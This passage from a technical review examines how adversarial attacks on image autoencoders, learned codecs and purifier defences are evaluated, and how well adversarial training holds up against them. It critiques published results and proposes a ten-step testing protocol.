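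It is unfair to call a defence broken because it fails in a norm it was never meant to cover. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that to refute a claim of robustness up to an L2 length of 1.5, an attacker has to stay within that limit. They still consider attacks outside the limit important, because those show how useful the defence would be in practice. For an autoencoder trained with an L-infinity budget, the tester should therefore report PGD results within that budget as the test of the claim, and Carlini-Wagner distances separately.

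### Retraining on stored attack images

A method that takes less computation is to attack a network once, add the altered images to the training set and train again. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four attacks. For each attack, the researchers added up to 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 originals. After retraining, they measured accuracy on a stored set of altered test images and attacked the network again. The table shows the results with 50,000 added images.

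| Attack | Success rate before retraining | Accuracy on stored images after retraining | Success rate of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100% | 90.80% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.13% | 99% |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.07$ | 92.82% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| One perturbation for all images | 82% | 91.09% | 13% |

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the label. A separate generator network produced the single perturbation used for all images.

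With all four defences, accuracy on the stored images is within about two points of the 92.37% that the original classifier achieved on clean images. But new Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks succeeded almost every time, because they used the gradients of the retrained network. Accuracy on the stored images only measures how well the network handles those particular perturbations. Carlini warns in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that a held-out set of attack images is not an adaptive attack.

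Retraining may have forced Carlini-Wagner to change the images more, even though the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, because it has no limit on the size of its changes. In the earlier example, an autoencoder stretches one pixel by 3 and 99 others by 2. Carlini-Wagner changes only the most sensitive pixel, so retraining on the stored images makes the autoencoder ignore changes to that pixel alone. A new attack can still succeed by changing one of the other 99, but the distance it needs rises by half, from $\tau/3$ to $\tau/2$. Thakur and colleagues report success rates without the corresponding distances, so we can't tell whether something similar happened to their classifier.

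The FGSM result is easier to interpret because the budget was fixed. The success rate of a new attack fell by more than half, but without a multi-step attack at the same budget, we don't know how much of the drop is due to gradient masking.

An attacker without access to a network's weights can craft attacks on a substitute network, as Tramèr and colleagues did to fool the one-step-trained classifier. Thakur and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that retraining makes networks easy to defend, since their reason is that real attackers rarely have continuing access to the weights.

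### Attacks that fail for want of gradient

A weak attack can make even an ordinary autoencoder look robust. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute this to layers that nearly erase parts of the gradient. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its weight matrix. A singular value of 0.001 makes the corresponding part of the gradient a thousand times smaller, and two such layers in a row could make it a million times smaller.

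Their attack, GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers), also uses the changes inside the network. Let $s_k$ be the distance between the clean and attacked activations after layer $k$ of an autoencoder with $n$ layers, and let $s_{\text{out}}$ be the output distortion. GRILL maximises their product,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; s_{\text{out}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}s_k,$$

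whose gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}s_k\Big)\nabla s_{\text{out}} \;+\; s_{\text{out}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\nabla s_k.$$

Suppose the gradient of the output distortion has shrunk to a millionth by the time it reaches the pixels. Gradients from the early layers pass through fewer matrices. GRILL multiplies a layer's distortion by the output distortion, so if the gradient of the first layer's distortion has length 0.2 and the output distortion is 0.5, that layer still contributes a gradient of length 0.1. Both distortions are zero at the clean image, which makes the gradient of their product zero, so GRILL has to start from small random noise.

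The GRILL attack was tested on five autoencoders, including TC-VAE, a VAE with a penalty on dependence between the coordinates of its latent code, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. In each test, one perturbation was optimised for all images under an L-infinity budget, and the average L2 output distortion was measured on 2,000 images. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest standard attack. The last column covers autoencoders with a defence that adjusts the latent code before decoding, which both attacks took into account.

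| Autoencoder | Layers with near-zero singular values | Gain without the defence | Largest gain with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Many | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE | Last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | 15% |
| TC-VAE | None extreme | Up to 13% | 35% |
| $\beta$-VAE | None extreme | Little or none | 78% |
| MAE | None extreme | None on average | None |

Without the defence, the gains roughly follow the singular values. With it, GRILL gained 78% on the $\beta$-VAE, which has no layers with extreme singular values, so singular values can't fully explain the gains. GRILL gained 102% on NVAE, but the defence reduced the distortion from both attacks, so GRILL roughly doubled a smaller distortion. On the MAE, the defence was less effective to begin with.

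Running the NVAE and DiffAE decoders takes a lot of computation, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran only the encoders and compared GRILL only with latent attacks. The product presumably used a distance at the end of the encoder instead of the output distortion. The 38% to 57% is therefore a gain over latent attacks, and an ordinary output attack on NVAE might have closed some of the gap.

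It is also unclear why GRILL works. In a linear autoencoder, small singular values can't keep a gradient-based attack from finding a harmful perturbation, because the gradient of the shift loss, $2J^\top J\delta$, is small along a singular direction only if changes in that direction hardly affect the output. The explanation therefore has to involve nonlinearity, such as a layer that suppresses small changes and responds strongly to larger ones. Small gradients alone also don't necessarily stop an attack, because GRILL and the standard attacks all use Adam, which rescales the steps for each pixel.

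Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found evidence for multiplying the sum of the layer distances by the output factor $s_{\text{out}}$. When they removed this factor and maximised only the sum, the attack became weaker, especially on NVAE. But if the gradient of the output distortion is nearly zero, multiplying the rest of the gradient by $s_{\text{out}}$ changes only its length, not its direction. One possible reason for the benefit is that batches with more damage get more weight in Adam's running averages.

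They trained the $\beta$-VAE and TC-VAE from scratch and used pretrained versions of the other three. They do not describe any of the five as adversarially trained. Their results therefore show that standard attacks can overstate the robustness of ordinary autoencoders, but they do not show whether adversarial training makes the overstatement worse.

Adversarial training could well produce more near-zero singular values, since it trains the network not to respond to harmful directions. These values can reflect real robustness. In the linear example $W = P + g\,uv^\top$, adversarial training reduces $g$ to zero, so changes along $v$ no longer affect the autoencoder's output. A tester who finds near-zero singular values should try GRILL before deciding whether they indicate robustness or a weak attack.

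### Attacks designed for the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the stated budget and access. Running many standard attacks doesn't meet this definition. For example, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that Sabre, a recent classifier defence, fails once one line of its code is corrected. Sabre's developers replied that they had used five widely used kinds of attack, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, and had considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper.

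A defence may be weaker than claimed even if its developers tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, most of which had been tested this way. Using only known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the claimed figure. Their attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own, and no single attack would have worked against all thirteen.

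One of the thirteen defenses was a classifier built from a VAE. For each class, it drew ten random latent codes, decoded each into an image and a label, and combined four terms into a score. Standard attacks seemed to fail, and accuracy stayed above zero even with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on MNIST. But when Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations a few thousand times per image, accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because the classifier's randomness made it misclassify an unaltered image in 5% to 10% of attempts.

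They looked at the four terms separately and found that only the error in the decoded label mattered. They increased the number of codes to 100 during the attack to find perturbations that worked whatever codes the classifier drew. Ordinary PGD on the label error alone lowered accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, they also succeeded on every image by matching its internal features to those of an image from another class, much as a targeted latent attack on an autoencoder does.

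An attack that is too weak also makes adversarial training less effective. Several of the thirteen defences combined adversarial training with another protection, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added protection weakens the attack that generates the training images, the network never trains on the worst perturbations.

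An adversarially trained autoencoder often has no extra component to attack, so an adaptive attack means choosing the loss, starting points and step size for that model. A developer who trained with a latent attack, for instance, should be especially careful to test attacks on the output. For a VAE that samples its code, the attacker should average the gradient over several samples. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness and checking that the attack then succeeds, since a failure would point to a fault in the attack.

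Some autoencoders round the latent code to a fixed set of values, which blocks the gradient. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. GRILL doesn't directly apply to these discrete codes.

### A test protocol

The steps below adapt the advice of Carlini and colleagues to autoencoders. They warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, so an ineffective defence could pass every check. Before starting, the tester fixes the weights, measures the reconstruction error on clean images, and chooses a budget and a damage threshold $\tau$.

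1. Try random noise within the budget, with 10,000 or more draws per image on a small set of images. If noise does more damage than the gradient attacks in the later steps, those attacks are not working.

2. Run FGSM and PGD from at least ten random starts, and check the size of the gradient before taking its sign. A zero gradient at the start makes the result meaningless. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, the PGD attack has a fault, such as an unsuitable step size. If random starts greatly increase the damage from an attack that normally has a useful gradient at the clean image, gradient masking is likely.

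3. Double the number of PGD steps until the damage stops growing. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255. If the damage is still growing when the tester stops, the result overstates the robustness. If it repeatedly rises and falls, the steps may be too large.

4. Change the loss. The tester should try the shift from the clean reconstruction, the error against the original image and several target images, with both L2 and cosine distance. If another loss produces more L2 output distortion than the L2 shift loss does, the attack with the shift loss has not found the worst perturbation.

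5. Attack the latent code, the output and the product of the two, and measure the output distortion each time. If a latent attack or GRILL does more damage to the output than the output attack, the output attack has got stuck. If the code moves far and the output hardly changes under any of the attacks, the decoder may really ignore those changes.

6. Increase the budget well beyond the one used in training, and plot the worst damage at each size. The curve must never fall, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 provides another check, since it lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. If two clean reconstructions are 10 apart, replacing both images with grey must move at least one reconstruction by 5 or more. If the attack does less damage than that to both images, it has failed.

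7. Run Carlini-Wagner without a budget and report the distances. It should succeed on every image for which some other valid image has a reconstruction at least $\tau$ away. The tester should also compare its distances with the L2 lengths of the PGD perturbations that reached $\tau$. If a PGD perturbation is shorter, Carlini-Wagner has not found the minimum.

8. Attack without the trained model's gradients. One way is to estimate the gradient from the outputs for slightly different inputs. Another is to compute perturbations on an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture and training data, and try them on the trained one. If either method does more damage than an attack with full access, the trained model is probably masking its gradients.

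9. Design an adaptive attack based on the results so far, and run it through the complete system with its final weights. If it clearly beats the standard attacks, their results were too favourable. The tester should then keep improving the adaptive attack until further changes make no difference.

10. Keep the worst result for each image across all attacks within the same budget, then average over the images. Suppose one attack distorts two reconstructions by 1 and 5, and another distorts them by 5 and 1. Each attack averages 3, but an attacker who can use both averages 5. If the combined figure is much higher than the figure for the best single attack, different attacks are failing on different images, and the tester should find out why.

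## Reconstruction quality under attack after adversarial training

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of adversarial training on an ordinary image autoencoder. Such a test would involve training the autoencoder on perturbed images, attacking it with both FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and comparing its reconstructions with those of an undefended copy. The closest results come from image compression, from autoencoders trained to keep their latent codes stable, and from the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

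### Image compression

A learned image codec is an autoencoder that rounds its latent code and stores it as a file. Its training loss adds the file size to a weighted reconstruction error. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, adversarially trained four such codecs and measured how much each one magnifies a perturbation:

$$\Delta\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert G(x+\delta)-G(x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}.$$

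PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses squared error in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller error. A codec whose output distortion is as long as the input perturbation has a $\Delta$PSNR of 0, and every 20 dB multiplies the distortion's length by ten. The table shows the reported $\Delta$PSNR averages as ratios of output distortion length to perturbation length.

| Codec | Ratio before adversarial training | Ratio after |
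|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Ballé 2018 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Minnen | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Cheng 2020 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Training reduced the output distortion by 35% to 48%, but the codecs still multiplied the perturbation's norm by about three or more. Chen and Ma used the perturbed image as the reconstruction target, so even perfect training would have reduced that factor only to 1. Training removed about half of the excess above 1.

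When the perturbations used in training were limited to a mean squared change of 0.0001, or about 2.5/255 for a typical pixel value, the codecs compressed clean images roughly as well as before. With a limit of 0.001, or about 8/255, they became more robust but compressed clean images much worse, especially at high quality settings.

Chen and Ma report results for the adversarially trained codecs only under their own attack, which they also used in training. The attack shrinks the perturbation when its L2 norm exceeds a budget and otherwise pushes the reconstruction away from the clean one. They probably recomputed the perturbations for the trained codecs, though they don't say so explicitly. Their perturbations transferred poorly between codecs, so reused ones would probably have done less damage than the table shows.

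Another of their experiments makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the gain. When they compressed images 50 times in a row, the images built up severe distortions with an undefended codec and far fewer with the adversarially trained one. Repeated compression uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain this difference.

Chen and Ma also tried Carlini-Wagner and 16-step iterative FGSM on undefended codecs. At the same L2 budget, Carlini-Wagner did slightly more damage than their own attack, and iterative FGSM did the least. On an undefended Ballé 2018 codec, FGSM and two variants, including PGD, reached only 8 to 9 dB, a ratio of 2.5 to 2.8, while the trained versions of that codec averaged 3.1 under Chen and Ma's stronger attack. A tester who used FGSM on the undefended codec and Chen and Ma's attack on the trained one could therefore conclude that training had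 made the codec more vulnerable. FGSM is weak here partly because the budget is measured in L2.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, report a larger gain under an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. They attacked six codecs with 40 steps of PGD and fine-tuned the one whose reconstructions degraded most, alternating between clean and perturbed batches. The attack lowered this codec's PSNR by 61.55% before fine-tuning and by 12.28% afterwards. Its PSNR on clean images was about 35 dB, so if fine-tuning left that roughly unchanged, the loss fell from roughly 22 dB to 4 dB.

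Adversarial training reduced the combined loss for file size and reconstruction error from 74.05 to 3.316 under attack, but raised it by 54% on clean images, from 1.095 to 1.69. Zhu and colleagues had also picked the codec with the most room for improvement. The same attack reduced PSNR by only 21.03% in a similar codec that had attention layers and had not been adversarially trained.

Their PGD attack may also have been too weak. On the low-quality versions of all six codecs, iterative FGSM with a slightly smaller budget did more damage than PGD. PGD took steps of 0.01, a third of its budget, while FGSM took steps of 0.0001. On the high-quality codec they later fine-tuned, PGD was clearly the stronger attack, but they tested the fine-tuned version only with the PGD settings used in training. An attack with smaller steps might do more damage than 12.28%.

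*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Prior Knowledge Distillation for Robust Image Compression* (2024) reports that applying adversarial training directly to codecs brought only relatively minor improvements, and adding distillation raised the gain to at most 23%. Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, suggest that adversarial training may move a codec's weak regions instead of shrinking them. If it only moved them, a new attack on the trained codec would do as much damage as before. Zhu and colleagues ran a new attack on the fine-tuned codec and found much less damage, so the weak regions seem to have shrunk, at least under that attack.

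### Keeping the latent code stable

Several earlier methods train the encoder to give an image and its perturbed version similar codes. They add a penalty of the form

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \Delta\big(q(z|x),\, q(z|x+\delta)\big)$$

to the VAE's training loss, where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues introduced smooth encoders of this kind in 2020. A later paper from the same group, *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), describes the two steps: find the input change that moves the code furthest, then train the encoder to resist it. Smooth encoders use a Wasserstein distance for $\Delta$, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) uses KL divergence and finds the perturbation with PGD.

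In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to a deterministic autoencoder, which outputs a single code per image. They train the codes to follow a mixture of Gaussians, so that similar images form clusters. They also use FGSM to find input changes that move the code, and train the perturbed codes to follow the same mixture.

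This requirement alone would not stop an attack, because a perturbed image could land in the wrong cluster without changing the overall distribution. Saseendran and colleagues therefore also couple each perturbed code to its clean counterpart. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the mixture, they train the joint covariance of clean and perturbed codes towards

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma & \alpha\Sigma\\ \alpha\Sigma & \Sigma\end{pmatrix}.$$

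The covariance of the difference between the two codes is then $2(1-\alpha)\Sigma$. At $\alpha = 0$, a perturbed code is typically as far from its clean counterpart as two unrelated codes are from each other. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the typical distance is about two thirds smaller than at $\alpha = 0$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the codes are identical. The reconstruction loss uses only clean images, with random noise added to their codes.

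Saseendran and colleagues tested this autoencoder and several others with maximum damage attacks under L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. The table shows their MNIST results. The first three number columns give the MS-SSIM between the clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means identical. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of newly generated images. FID compares the features a vision network extracts from two sets of images, and lower values are better.

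| Model | Limit 1 | Limit 3 | Limit 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 43.21 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47.34 |
| Deterministic, no adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 38.89 |
| Deterministic, without coupling | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 40.16 |
| Deterministic, with coupling | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.37 |

The three deterministic models give the clearest comparison because they differ only in how they use perturbed images. At a limit of 3, adversarial training with coupling raised the similarity from 0.37 to 0.82 and worsened the FID by only about 0.5. The title's claim that robustness need not reduce image quality is nearly right for MNIST. The FID is much better than the VAE's because of the mixture of Gaussians, not adversarial training.

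Smooth encoders also improved considerably on the ordinary VAE. On CelebA at a limit of 3, they reached a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.58 for the VAE and 0.93 for the coupled autoencoder. However, their FID was 2 to 4 points worse than the VAE's on all four datasets, and each training iteration took twice as long as with the FGSM-based method because smooth encoders use PGD.

One-step training can produce gradient masking, so the FGSM-based result needs more caution. It helps that the test attacks used a different norm from the training attacks, and that the maximum damage attack also used a different objective. The attacks also moved the inputs away from the clean images. At a limit of 5, the attacked MNIST inputs had a similarity of 0.78 to the originals for the coupled autoencoder and 0.86 for the VAE, so the attack on the coupled autoencoder changed its inputs more visibly and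 still did less damage. A separate test with several losses and random restarts would make the result more convincing.

### Training against altered latent codes

Lu and Chen instead protect the latent code as it passes from the encoder to a separate decoder. Their attack uses up to ten PGD steps to maximise the squared error between the decoder's outputs for the original and altered codes. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the reconstructions of ordinary VAEs got steadily worse as the limit on the change to the code increased. Deterministic versions of the same networks were more robust.

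Adversarial training of the decoder helps against small changes to the code. This is little evidence that it helps against attacks on the image, because limiting the code changes used in training doesn't limit how far the encoder moves the code when pixels are perturbed. In the earlier example of a sensitive encoder, a pixel perturbation of length 0.5 moved the code by 5, a hundred times as far as the code changes that Lu and Chen trained with. A decoder could be completely robust to code changes of the size it was trained on and still fail against FGSM on the image.

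### The Stable Diffusion encoder

Stable Diffusion generates and edits images in the latent space of a VAE, whose decoder turns the final latent code into pixels. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned this VAE's encoder on 100,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, left the decoder frozen, and called the result Smooth Robust Latent VAE (SRL-VAE). The ten-step PGD attack had an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.02.

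The existing image generator needs the codes of clean images to stay roughly where they were. Lee and colleagues therefore add a holding term to the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\alpha\big(\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\rVert_2^2\big) + \text{MSE}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big) + \lambda\,\text{LPIPS}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the new encoder's outputs for the clean image, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the original encoder's. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the codes closer to their original positions. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.01$.

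On 5,000 clean photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46 dB, or about 16% less squared error. The FID of the reconstructions improved from 8.79 to 7.92, but LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. The changes on ImageNet were similar. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve fidelity as well as robustness.

The clean results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The original VAE's training included a GAN loss, while the fine-tuning uses only pixel error and LPIPS. More training on pixel error would tend to raise PSNR even without perturbed images. The paper has no control that fine-tunes the encoder on clean images with the same loss and number of updates. A shift towards pixel error doesn't explain the better FID as easily, but that improvement could also come from the additional training.

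Lee and colleagues tested robustness with tools that protect pictures from unauthorised editing. PhotoGuard, for example, adds a perturbation that moves the encoder's code towards that of an unrelated image, so Stable Diffusion produces a useless edit. The researchers edited 100 ImageNet pictures with and without protection and computed the FID between the two sets of edits. A low FID means the protection had little effect.

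| Protection | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, 16/255 | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist, 8/255 | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze, strongest setting | 86.4 | 57.3 |

All three protections became much less effective, including PhotoGuard at twice the training budget. FID computed from only 100 images is noisy and biased upwards, so the perturbations may not be the cause of some of the remaining distance.

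The main weakness of this test is that the perturbations were probably computed against the original encoder. Lee and colleagues never mention recomputing them for SRL-VAE in the paper or its supplement, and they describe editing the "same protected images" with both encoders. They use Glaze as a finished, black-box program, so they could hardly have aimed it at the new encoder. The experiment therefore seems to measure whether perturbations made for the original encoder transfer to SRL-VAE, rather than white-box robustness.

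Transfer is still a realistic threat for this application, because an artist who has already published a protected picture can't update it when someone releases a new encoder. But an attacker who knows about SRL-VAE can run PhotoGuard's optimisation on the new encoder. SRL-VAE might fail against this attack, as Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers did against attackers with full access. It may do better, since its training used multi-step attacks on the current encoder, but the published results don't test this.

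Lee and colleagues plot how far the latent code moves when they change the image along two random directions, and find a smoother surface for SRL-VAE. These plots don't show how well reconstructions hold up under attack, because an attacker looks for the worst direction, which two random ones will almost certainly miss.

#### The effect of the holding term

Lee and colleagues also varied the weight of the holding term. The clean results below are for COCO, and the others are for reconstructions of images protected by PhotoGuard. The two sets of images differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

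| Encoder | Clean PSNR | Clean LPIPS | Clean FID | Protected PSNR | Protected LPIPS | Protected FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.14 | 8.79 | 19.67 | 0.67 | 109.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | – | – | – | 21.79 | 0.55 | 75.85 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 24.46 | 0.15 | 7.92 | 27.23 | 0.32 | 28.47 |
| $\alpha = 0.001$ | – | – | – | 28.38 | 0.31 | 19.90 |
| No holding term | 26.55 | 0.23 | 15.46 | – | – | – |

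Reconstructions of protected images improve as the holding term weakens, with most of the PSNR gain coming as $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Without the term, clean PSNR rises to 26.55 dB but LPIPS and FID become much worse, which is consistent with blurrier images that have less pixel error. This makes it more likely that blur also explains part of the smaller PSNR gain at $\alpha = 0.01$.

The table has both clean and protected results only for $\alpha = 0.01$, so it doesn't fully show the trade-off. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the encoder might still reconstruct clean images well, which would make it the better choice, or it might already have lost much of their detail.

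#### Whether SRL-VAE was the first

Adversarial training methods tailored for VAEs existed before Lee and colleagues claimed to have introduced the first one. The smooth encoders method, published five years earlier, trains a VAE's encoder on worst-case input changes. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* adds a PGD-based term to the VAE objective, and Chen and Ma adversarially trained codecs built on VAEs. Lee and colleagues cite none of these. The three examples contradict their claim even without counting Saseendran and colleagues, whose autoencoder is not a VAE, or Lu and Chen, who perturb codes instead of images.

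A narrower claim may hold, because the earlier methods did not fine-tune the encoder of a large image generator while keeping its codes compatible with the existing decoder and generator. The holding term addresses this compatibility problem, which doesn't arise when a developer trains a new autoencoder from scratch.

### Estimates for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner

Chen and Ma ran both iterative FGSM and Carlini-Wagner on reconstructions, but report these results only for undefended codecs. Li and colleagues consider both attacks on an adversarially trained autoencoder, but judge it by the label a classifier assigns to its output. We can still use the codec results to estimate what a direct test might find.

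If output distortion grows in proportion to the perturbation, with ratio $r$, a Carlini-Wagner attack needs a perturbation of length $\tau/r$ to reach the damage threshold $\tau$. Adversarial training reduced the ratio for Ballé 2018 from 4.9 to 3.1, which would increase the required length by about 59%. Across the four codecs, the increase would be between 55% and 94%, but the attack's success rate would not show this benefit.

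This estimate could be too high or too low. Chen and Ma found that the ratio in a real codec changes with the size of the perturbation. Carlini-Wagner was also slightly stronger than their attack before training. If its advantage grew after training, the increase in distance would be smaller than estimated.

The results of Zhu and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the damage FGSM can do to an adversarially trained codec. Their PGD attack lowered the trained codec's PSNR by 12.28%. If that attack came close to the worst perturbation in its budget, FGSM with the same budget could not lower PSNR by much more. Iterative FGSM with a slightly smaller budget lowered the undefended codec's PSNR by 30.32%, so adversarial training would reduce the damage by more than half. A stronger attack on the trained codec could raise the upper limit, and neither figure comes from single-step FGSM.

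The missing experiment would not take much computation. Chen and Ma fine-tuned a codec with 1,000 updates of about 22 seconds each, or roughly six hours on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. Their Carlini-Wagner attack uses 1,000 steps for each value of its constant, and FGSM needs only a few. Running both attacks on their trained codecs would replace the estimates above with measurements.

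## Adversarially trained autoencoders in front of a classifier

Some developers protect a classifier by placing an autoencoder, which researchers call a purifier, in front of it. The autoencoder $G$ reconstructs the image $x$, which may have been attacked, and the classifier $F$ then classifies the reconstruction, so the system computes $F(G(x))$. The defence works if the classifier still assigns the right label, so testers report accuracy instead of output distortion. A purifier is attractive because the developer can leave the classifier unchanged and perhaps reuse the purifier with other classifiers.

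### Attacking the classifier alone

In an oblivious attack, the attacker doesn't know about the autoencoder and computes perturbations against the classifier alone. A white-box attacker computes the gradient through both networks.

A two-pixel example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the second pixel is 0 in all clean images, and the classifier compares the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ with a threshold. With an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the best attack on the classifier alone moves the image along $(1, 5)$ and shifts the score by $\sqrt{26}\,\varepsilon \approx 5.1\varepsilon$. If a purifier sets the second pixel to 0, the same perturbation shifts the score by only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.2\varepsilon$, 26 times less. But an attacker who knows about the purifier puts the whole budget into the first pixel and shifts the score by $\varepsilon$, which is about a fifth of the worst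 shift without the purifier.

An oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack is especially easy to defend against. With the usual settings, it searches for the smallest change that flips the label, so the altered image ends up just across the classifier's decision boundary, and almost any change by the purifier can push it back. The CIFAR-10 system of Li and colleagues classified 63.5% of clean images correctly and 62.7% of images from an oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack. When they attacked the purifier and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

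Their black-box test had the same weakness. They trained a substitute for the whole system, starting from 150 images, and attacked the substitute. Accuracy on the resulting Carlini-Wagner images was 61.3%, probably because a perturbation that barely crosses the substitute's boundary often doesn't cross the real system's.

Newer purifiers built on generative models also lose much of their apparent robustness in white-box tests. *FlowPure* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy for every method it evaluates when the attacker has gradients for both the purifier and the classifier, and concludes that none is practically viable in that setting.

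### AdvAE on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues call their adversarially trained purifier AdvAE. They freeze a classifier trained on clean images and train only the purifier, using fresh PGD perturbations computed through both networks. The CIFAR-10 purifier is a U-net, because an ordinary bottleneck blurs such images and lowers the classifier's accuracy. The U-net's shortcuts carry fine detail past the bottleneck, so it is only loosely an autoencoder.

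They compare AdvAE with an adversarially trained classifier and with the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which Liao, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. HGD learns to make the classifier respond to the denoised image as it does to the clean one. The table shows accuracy under white-box attacks on the complete system.

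| Attack | No defence | HGD | AdvAE | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 22.6% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 10.4% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

AdvAE raises accuracy under PGD from 10.4% to 43.6%, close to what adversarial training of the classifier achieves. The test used 1,000 images per attack, so each accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods under FGSM could therefore be chance, but the 4.6-point difference under PGD is less likely to be. PGD used the same ten-step settings as in training, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy of both methods.

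Liao and colleagues say that HGD makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, but here it did slightly worse than no defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training images, which were attacked once in advance, using the classifier alone. HGD therefore never trained on perturbations designed to get past HGD itself.

AdvAE loses 25.7 points of accuracy on clean images, while the adversarially trained classifier loses 18.1. This classifier is also a fairly weak baseline, since the large network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about eight points two years earlier, with similar accuracy under PGD.

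### What the near-zero figures mean

Li and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as L2-bounded but state no bound. They give a learning rate of 0.2 and a maximum of 1,000 iterations, but don't report the distances between the original and attacked images. If the attack had no distance limit, as in its standard form, we should expect an accuracy near zero for any useful classifier, however robust. All four systems in the table score between 0.0% and 0.2%, so we can't tell from these figures which is hardest to attack.

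The 0.2% score shows that the combined system's gradients were good enough to guide the attack, so gradient masking didn't stop it. It doesn't show that AdvAE is as fragile as the undefended classifier, because AdvAE could score the same even if fooling it took perturbations three times as long as those that fool the undefended classifier.

More than 40% of images withstood PGD but not Carlini-Wagner. On those images, Carlini-Wagner either changed some pixel value by more than the 8/255 budget or found a perturbation within it that PGD had missed. Only the second would be evidence against AdvAE's robustness under the budget it was trained for. Reporting the largest pixel change for each image would have shown which occurred.

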